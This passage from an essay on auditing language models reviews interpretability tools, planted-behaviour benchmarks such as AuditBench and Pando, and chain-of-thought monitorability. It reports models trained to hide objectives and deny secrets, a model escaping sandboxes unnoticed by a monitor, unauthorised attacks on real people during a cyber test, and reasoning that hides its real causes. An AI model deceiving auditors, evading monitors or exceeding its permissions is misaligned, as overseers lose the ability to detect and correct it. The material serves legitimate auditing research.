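where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Three Claude models reached roughly 0.6 to 0.8, each at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

This training alone would not produce readable English, since the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

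The descriptions helped researchers find the cause of a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English speakers in another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating these users as Russian, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In a separate test, the model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time.

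In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that a good reconstruction of an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation. They imagine a description with two parts: the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. The second part, which explains what the state does, could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording points to the same region of activations.

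Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own measurements support this. They deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is encouraging. But deleting a false claim on a related topic also hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one, so a false claim can still help the reconstruction if its topic is related. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training. The experiment did not cover claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most in an audit.

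Besides using the score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, look for recurring themes, and confirm each case study by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent confirmation is unavailable where an auditor needs it most, because nobody already knows the hidden aims of a deployed model.

The objection to the reconstruction score seems right to me, but the claim that no check is available is too strong. The experiment with "rabbit" and "mouse" needed no known answer, and Šekrst and Geld propose making it routine. An auditor would edit the doubtful part of a description, turn the edit into a change in the activations, and see whether the model then behaves as the new wording predicts. This can support a claim about how the model uses a state, but the auditor would still have to argue separately that the state deserves a name such as "belief".

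### Whether single neurons are readable

Sparse autoencoders and verbalizers are trained models, so an audit that relies on one also needs a version record for it and some assurance that it represents the audited model faithfully. Neurons are part of the audited model, so a hash of its weights covers them. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the open model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two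 related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives measurements for a related model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used each description to tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text, succeeding 95 per cent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description may be enough to rule out random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

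*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, suggests that earlier researchers found neurons confusing because they mostly looked at which texts activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospels, and in each case it adds the name "John". In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

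Readable neurons help an auditor, but the auditor still needs context, because knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not show which John the model means. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

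In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire measurement had also left out a part of the network that is active for every token. With that part included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 8.

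These results do not contradict Cammarata's figure, which concerns how many jobs a neuron has. inneratom-ai plans to test it separately. Even if every neuron had one clear job, an auditor could not read 286,000 descriptions for each token of an answer. Software would have to select the relevant ones, and the auditor would need a reason to trust the selection.

### Saying that nothing else is there

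Claims of absence are attractive in an audit because they seem to show that nothing is wrong. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes a tool reveals a model's true thoughts will treat the lack of a suspicious description as enough to clear the model.

Every available tool covers only part of the model. Anthropic's J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap use to translate internal vectors into words, accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to a passage Viswanath quotes in a forum comment. Viswanath inserted concepts into a Llama model using only the part of the activations that the J-lens does not cover. The model denied any insertion, but the corresponding word became much more likely, and a natural language autoencoder identified the concept nearly every time. An auditor who used only the J-lens, or only asked the model, would have missed the inserted concept.

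Examining a model's internals can also refute a claim, based on its behaviour, that it lacks certain knowledge. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge and then show that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models treated this way for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor can show that knowledge remains much more easily than that it is gone, because one example of surviving knowledge is enough.

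In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words, and on tracing the causes of particular incidents. The team changed its focus partly because the work had become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its transcripts reveal less.

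### Several explanations for the same data

Researchers who study the same mechanism sometimes explain it differently. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a small network carries out a mathematical operation. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

More careful work may not always remove the ambiguity. Lan and colleagues cite research suggesting that several distinct circuits in a network can match the same behaviour equally well, so the data may not single out one explanation. This is called the problem of identifiability. For example, two separate groups of neurons might each be able to detect that an applicant has missed payments. One team could find the first group and another team the second, and each could show that its own group is sufficient.

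An auditor doesn't always need to know which explanation is correct. If every explanation that fits the evidence implies that the model uses the applicant's gender, the auditor can conclude that it does, even though the mechanism remains uncertain. If the explanations imply different behavior in some new situation, researchers can create that situation and test the model. The ambiguity is a serious problem when someone proposes to repair the model by removing one circuit, because another may still produce the same behavior.

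Some methods also find apparent structure in models that have learned nothing. A 2025 study by Heap and others, cited by Lan and colleagues, reported that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features from networks with random weights. This is probably because text has structure of its own, and even a random network preserves some of it. A feature that responds to French may therefore reflect the structure of the text more than anything the model has learned.

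The usual remedy is to run the same analysis on a random network and report how much better the trained network does. Experiments like the one with Dallas are less exposed to the problem, because a random network would not answer "Austin", and swapping one of its features would not make it answer "Sacramento".

### Making the findings auditable

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for interpretability researchers to make their findings auditable. They argue that users in medicine or finance cannot rely on these findings while only specialists can tell a sound study from a weak one. Peer review ends when a journal or conference accepts a paper, and later corrections end up in forum posts and chat servers, where they are easy to lose.

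One proposal is a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, linked to the original claims. The community would use these discussions to develop guidelines, such as testing every method on a random network and reporting the cases where it failed. Software would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone refuted one of these, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people who follow them.

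Critics might object that the field is too young for standards and that checklists give a false sense of rigour. Lan and colleagues partly share this concern and want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. The bigger weakness is that the platform depends on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any. They hope researchers will volunteer in order to build a public record of their reviews.

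Šekrst and Geld suggest a smaller reform that a single company could adopt immediately. Reports based on natural language autoencoders would split each description into two fields, one identifying a state and the other explaining its role. The explanation would count as a hypothesis until it had passed an experimental test. The report would also state how often the tool invents checkable details, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims that readers cannot check.

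An auditor who wants to reuse a finding about BankGPT's internals needs facts that a research paper may leave out. The record should include the hash of the weights, the layer, the exact inputs and the version of any tool the researchers trained. It should also list the analyses they tried and dropped, because someone who tests twenty ways of measuring a circuit and reports only the best one may present a chance result as a real mechanism. After any fine-tuning, the direction that represented "gender" may no longer represent the same thing.

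## Tests of auditing methods on models with planted behaviours

Nobody knows what hidden aims, if any, a deployed model has, so nobody can tell when an auditing method misses one. To measure how often a method succeeds, researchers train an aim, a habit or a secret into an ordinary model, usually train the model to deny it, and confirm that the model behaves as intended. Auditors who do not know what was planted then investigate the model, and the researchers score their conclusions. Researchers call these test models "model organisms", by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

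Researchers can also give auditors different tools and see what each one adds. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) groups the techniques into training-data searches, black-box methods and white-box methods.

### The first games with human auditors

Most of these tests follow a design that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated systems that score answers during training, even where this meant exploiting errors in the scoring. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

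Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences between the teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show that examining the model's internals was necessary. Some training documents described the judges' errors, and a team could find these descriptions by searching the text.

Auditing games with human auditors produce few results because a team cannot play again once it has learned the answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with ten models and a single team of auditors, and concludes that its results cannot be used to estimate detection rates. Several of the techniques that looked promising were tried only after the auditors knew the answers. Later tests mostly use AI auditors, which can repeat a game as often as researchers like with no memory of earlier attempts.

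### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues tested three families of models that use a secret but deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another follows instructions written in a simple code without disclosing them. The third tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the coded instruction.

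The best techniques were prefilling and user sampling. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Models learn secrecy mainly for their own replies, so they may reveal the secret when writing as the user. Auditors using these techniques found the coded instruction and the gender more than 90 per cent of the time, though guessing would get the gender right half the time. Almost no technique worked when they asked directly for the secret word, but asking for it in another language improved the results.

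White-box methods also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain little trace of the secret. The same readings from the original models, which had not been trained on the secrets, gave the auditors almost no help, so the useful signal came from the planted secrets.

These results favour black-box methods, but the auditors had more control than a customer has. Many chat services do not let users write the start of the model's answer or make the model write the user's part.

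### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a much larger set of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours planted in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour either with sample conversations that show it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate discreet answers or by using a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Combining these choices gave four models per behaviour.

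The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
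| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques at the top of the table are all black-box, and they helped only when a second model wrote varied prompts for them. The white-box tools raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stricter training against confession.

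The training method affected auditors' success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained with documents and the milder training against confessing, and in 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained with conversations and the stricter training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

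Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can provide the right evidence without helping the auditor. For example, some of the models write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and the agents wasted their effort investigating them.

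Some of these failures reflect the limits of the auditor, Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind current ones. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence. Adding the autoencoder did help in one set of runs, where the agent found a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. Two of the black-box tools with a helper found it 15 times.

### Pando: models that explain themselves, and models that don't

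A white-box tool can look useful in a test even if a good question to the model would have revealed the same thing. In *Pando* (April 2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed a test to separate what such tools add from what questioning alone reveals. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled facts. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of the facts. A third learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong facts.

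The auditor sees ten decisions, may get the output of one tool, and has to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

A is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the listed evidence. D is the set of observed decisions, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about the model's decision Y on a new case X for someone who already has D and V. If the observed decisions and the explanation already determine Y, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

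The table gives the percentage of decisions that the auditor predicted correctly.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
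| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were correct, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box method, though the lead over relevance patching was within the margin of error (about two points for each figure). When the explanations were missing or misleading, only relevance patching and plain gradients clearly helped. Both measure how much each fact in the input influences the decision. The researchers found that most of the other tools mainly detected which facts were present, whether or not the model used them.

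The gain was small. A simple program with no access to the models' internals searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples and scored 78.5 per cent on the models with misleading explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. However, the program was given the form of the rule, which a real auditor would not know.

Relevance patching did better at finding which facts mattered. On a measure that accounts for both missed and wrongly named facts, where 100 is perfect, it scored 78.4 for models without explanation training, compared with 61.6 for the ten decisions alone. An auditor checking BankGPT for discrimination might care more about finding these facts than about predicting every decision, because they would show that the model uses a customer's age even if the exact cut-off remained unknown.

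An auditor of a real model usually doesn't know whether its explanations are correct. In this test, trusting a misleading explanation was slightly worse than having none.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If a developer has kept the checkpoint from before a round of training, an auditor can look for what that training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the earlier and later versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference in activations at a middle layer:

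δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j)

The passages were unrelated to the planted behaviour, but the differences often revealed it. The researchers translated δ_j into words and added it to the later model's activations to see how its writing changed. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary" and began to write about cakes when asked for a joke. One trained on risky financial advice began recommending tripling the risk.

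An AI agent given the activation differences identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 test models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. Both agents found the details harder to identify. The first scored at least four out of five for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

The method still worked on models with planted false facts when the researchers compared them with a version from before the developer had trained the model to chat, rather than the one from immediately before the planted training. An auditor with an older checkpoint may therefore still learn something, but needs a reliable version record to know which training steps separate it from the audited model.

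A developer may refuse to release an earlier checkpoint, or may have deleted it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the model with other companies' models instead. They first learn a shared list of features, the "atlas", from four open models. They then reconstruct the new model's activations h from the atlas features z as well as they can, using a matrix D, and study what remains:

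r = h − Dz

A second autoencoder extracts features from r, where anything specific to the new model should be easier to see. Wu and Che planted three aims in two models: advertising an invented dessert, defending ancient astronomy and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. They also tried two standard methods on one model, and these ranked their best matching features 12th and 9th. Suppressing the top six features during generation removed the planted behaviour completely.

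The ranking, however, compared transcripts in which the model pursued the aim with transcripts in which it did not, so the researchers already knew which conversations brought out the behaviour. The test shows that the method can locate the mechanism behind a known behaviour, but is weaker evidence that an auditor could use the method to discover an aim nobody suspected. The method would also miss any fault that all the comparison models share.

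### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a model on one subject. A real fault would more likely emerge over months of training on many subjects, and might leave fainter traces. If so, success rates on test models overstate how well auditors can find real faults.

Minder and colleagues raise this objection against their own results. They suspect that their models had overfitted and learned to represent the common subject of the training texts all the time. They found few or no readable traces after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and their agent mostly failed when they mixed the planted material with an equal amount of unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues had a similar problem. In an early draft, white-box methods did unrealistically well on the model with the secret word, so the researchers retrained it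 with ten times as much unrelated material.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection more systematically. The researchers planted three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. White-box methods still found the habit much more easily in some models than in others. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the developer's own training data than when they added them afterwards.

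The researchers also trained new models on the answers of the first ones, a process called distillation. Some auditors used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These auditors identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models and 16.3 per cent in the distilled ones. The distilled models had learned from ordinary answers, without the artificial texts that may have left obvious traces in the originals. All these models had only about a billion weights, and results may differ for larger ones.

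Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than they should be. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model. For instance, training had left some of the *Pando* models so prone to one-word answers that they could no longer explain a decision. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens, a simple white-box method, improved the most on the models that recovered the most general ability.

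The same researchers then planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, in another set of models. Among the models with this dosing bias, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about it. Among models with a gender bias, those that were better at conversation revealed less. These correlations do not support a simple rule that more realistic models are harder to audit.

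The researchers disagree about how to make test models more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated material as possible. Szablewski and colleagues found that an equal mixture made a habit harder to find in some models and easier in others. Wang and colleagues advise against adding general chat data unless there is another reason to do so, because it changed the style of their models' reasoning. They prefer to blend the trained weights with the original ones:

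W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

In one model, the planted bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and the model's other abilities had partly recovered. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak for the test.

Defenders of tests with planted behaviours can reply that failure in an easy test is still informative. If a tool cannot find a simple rule in a small model, as happened with several tools in *Pando*, there is little reason to trust it on a harder case. This argument holds only if the researchers have not damaged the test model, and it does not show that the methods that succeeded would also work elsewhere.

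A better reply is to try a method on faults that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this in November. Their method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer changes. The score is

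R = (behaviour after changing a share p of the weights) / (behaviour after changing all of them)

where only the weights that the training could adjust count towards p. The researchers first tried it on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would check the answers. Ten prompting attacks could not tell these models from well-behaved versions, but the new method could. It also worked on seven of the AuditBench models.

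They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With p at 5 per cent, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An extensive search had found neither of those two behaviours in the model. Safety training may make both harder to learn in any case, which may explain part of the difference. A test on Google's Gemma 3, which sometimes expresses distress in long conversations, avoids this problem by using harmless comparison behaviours, answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds. Again, the model needed fewer changes to learn the behaviour it already had than to learn the others.

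This is encouraging evidence that a method developed on planted behaviours can work on natural ones. But the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour and supply examples of it, and the method does not reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that BankGPT's base model has a hidden aim. An auditor's method detects such aims 60 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of models without one. The audit finds nothing. The probability that the model has a hidden aim is now

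(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895 ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden aim and 40 of those would pass the audit, along with 855 of the 900 models without one. The clean result has cut the risk by slightly more than half. If the audit had raised an alarm, the probability would have risen to 57 per cent, which would justify further investigation but not a verdict.

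How much a clean result is worth depends mostly on the detection rate. The table keeps the other two figures the same.

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 22.2%, the average on the hardest AuditBench models | 8.3% |
| 0% | 10.5% |

If an audit has a detection rate of zero, a model that passes is slightly more likely to have a hidden aim than it was before the audit, because only models without one ever trigger an alarm. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom the model favoured.

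The 60 per cent figure is close to the best result on AuditBench, but the 5 per cent false-alarm rate paired with it is probably too low. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the researchers tell the auditor to look for one, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. An auditor who made ten guesses about every model would also raise a false alarm on every unaltered one. To measure the real rate, researchers would have to include unaltered models and let the auditor answer that a model has no planted behaviour.

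A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If the bank hired another auditor whose method had the same error rates but made unrelated mistakes, a second clean result would lower the probability from 4.5 to about 1.9 per cent. An auditor who asked similar questions would add much less, as would a second probe on the same activations. Every practical method might miss some aims, since cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a trainer can give some kinds of model behaviours that no efficient test will detect.

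## The model's written reasoning and self-reports as evidence

An auditor can also read what a model wrote before it acted. Suppose BankGPT's transcript contains the line "The customer wants stable payments, so I'll suggest the 30-year fixed rate" just before the recommendation. This line is a log entry, like a tool call, but it also appears to describe how the model reached its decision. An auditor can check a tool call against the tool's own records, but has no second record against which to check the reasons for a recommendation.

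| Question | What could be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the log record the text accurately? | Someone deleted a sentence about the bank's profit margin | Compare the text with a hash published at the time |
| Did the text influence the action? | BankGPT would have recommended the same loan without the line | Change or remove the text and run the model again |
| Does the text state the real reasons? | The customer's age decided the matter, and the line doesn't mention it | Change the age and see whether the recommendation changes |

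A model's written reasoning can influence its action and still leave out the real reason. If the customer's age led BankGPT to write a line about stable payments, and that line led it to recommend the fixed rate, removing the line would change the recommendation. The auditor might then conclude that the line fully explained the recommendation and never test the effect of the customer's age.

### Whether to log the reasoning

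Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their Flight Recorder partly because it varies between providers and model versions, which they consider too unstable to record. Recording it also raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

In the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to log the model's written reasoning. They want investigators to be able to reconstruct how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. They cite guidance in which Google asks for intermediate reasoning only "where feasible" and warns that logs full of sensitive inputs become a target for attackers.

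The case for logging seems stronger to me. Differences in format make reasoning harder to search automatically, but someone investigating one incident only has to read the text from that incident. The Flight Recorder already encrypts sensitive content and stores it separately, so it could treat reasoning the same way. A contractual ban is harder to address, but the developer could keep the text and give the operator a hash of it. A court could later order disclosure and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the text.

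Without the agents' written reasoning, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have had little evidence of why the agents sought information about the scorer. A model's reasoning can also be more candid than its final answer. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. Auditors need access to both the reasoning and the outputs to make that comparison.

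Records of actions alone can also miss a lot. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the institute. Models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox (a closed environment) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped from the weakest sandbox without an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

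### Whether the text influences the action

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering that reasoning. A 2023 study by Lanham and others cut the text short or removed steps to see whether the model still reached the same answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether what follows is also wrong. If the answer is still correct, the altered step did not determine it.

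Models sometimes make errors in their written reasoning and then continue without relying on them, even without outside interference. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning a correction. The final answer is right, but the text doesn't accurately describe how the model reached it.

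Interfering with a model's written reasoning can also make the text seem more influential than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, and found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change many decisions. When the researchers compared partial reasoning with neutral filler, the content had a modest but statistically reliable effect. If deleting BankGPT's reasoning changes its loan decision, an auditor should therefore try replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text before concluding that the reasons mattered.

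Some of a model's written reasoning may come too late to influence its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research from the same year on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

### Whether the text gives the real reasons

Researchers usually test whether a model states its real reasons by asking it a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and others, reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20 per cent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

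In the same year, Emmons and others argued that this problem has a limit. If a model can follow a hint only by doing a calculation it cannot do silently, it has to write the calculation down, where a reader can see it. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models in October 2026. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a block of data attached to the question. The complex hint was a formula such as (X + D) mod 4, where the letters stand for numbers starting from A = 0. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which points to answer C. Another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the simple hint or worked through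 the formula. The score was

Δ = (share of questions where the model followed the hint without disclosing it) − (share where it chose the same answer with no hint)

For simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, Δ was close to zero for most models and 0.05 for GPT-5.5. The highest Δ for complex hints was 0.17, for Qwen3.5-122B, but on a different type of complex hint.

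These results support Emmons's argument, but the experiment cannot distinguish between models being unable to follow a hint silently and being less willing to follow it once they have to work it out in writing. A model's tendency to follow hints also does not predict its tendency to hide them. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always showed the calculation, while GPT-5.5 was only moderately likely to follow simple hints but the most likely to leave them out of its reasoning.

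The models also wrote down many calculations that they could have done silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, which further training could remove. They tested saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 to see how disclosure changes during training. After training on example answers, the model followed 19 per cent of simple hints and failed to acknowledge about 43 per cent of those it followed. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed only 15 per cent but failed to acknowledge about 57 per cent of those. The earlier checkpoint might write that its calculation gave C but that it would choose B because the attached data gave B, whereas the later one tended to construct a new argument for the hinted answer, which would be more likely to mislead an auditor.

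### Causes that nobody planted

In real conversations, the causes of a model's answer can be harder to guess than a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 answered that a line of code produces random numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the error. The model made it in 26 of 30 answers with those names, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

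Most of these tests used models with their written reasoning turned off. When the researchers ran the system on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the reasoning, and some cases where the reasoning was unfaithful. An investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a bank could afford to check BankGPT's stated reasons this way whenever a customer disputes a recommendation, though it would still need to think of the right edits to try.

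In July 2026, a false reason accompanied real harm in AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

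*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This suggests that its written belief that the targets were simulated was not the whole reason for the attacks. The contradiction does not prove that the model knew during the task that attacking would harm real people, because the direct question may have prompted it to consider something it had ignored.

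### How much a model can do silently

If a model can do more without writing, the argument that difficult misconduct must show up in its written reasoning covers fewer cases. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best model managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes, 凤凰网 reports.

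Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers instruct them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to omit the content, this test doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported that their latest models' reasoning is harder to monitor.

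Telling agents about a monitor can also change what they write. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it did this. A company that logs reasoning should therefore be cautious about taking a lack of suspicious text as reassurance, particularly if its agents can find out about the log.

### Reports about internal states

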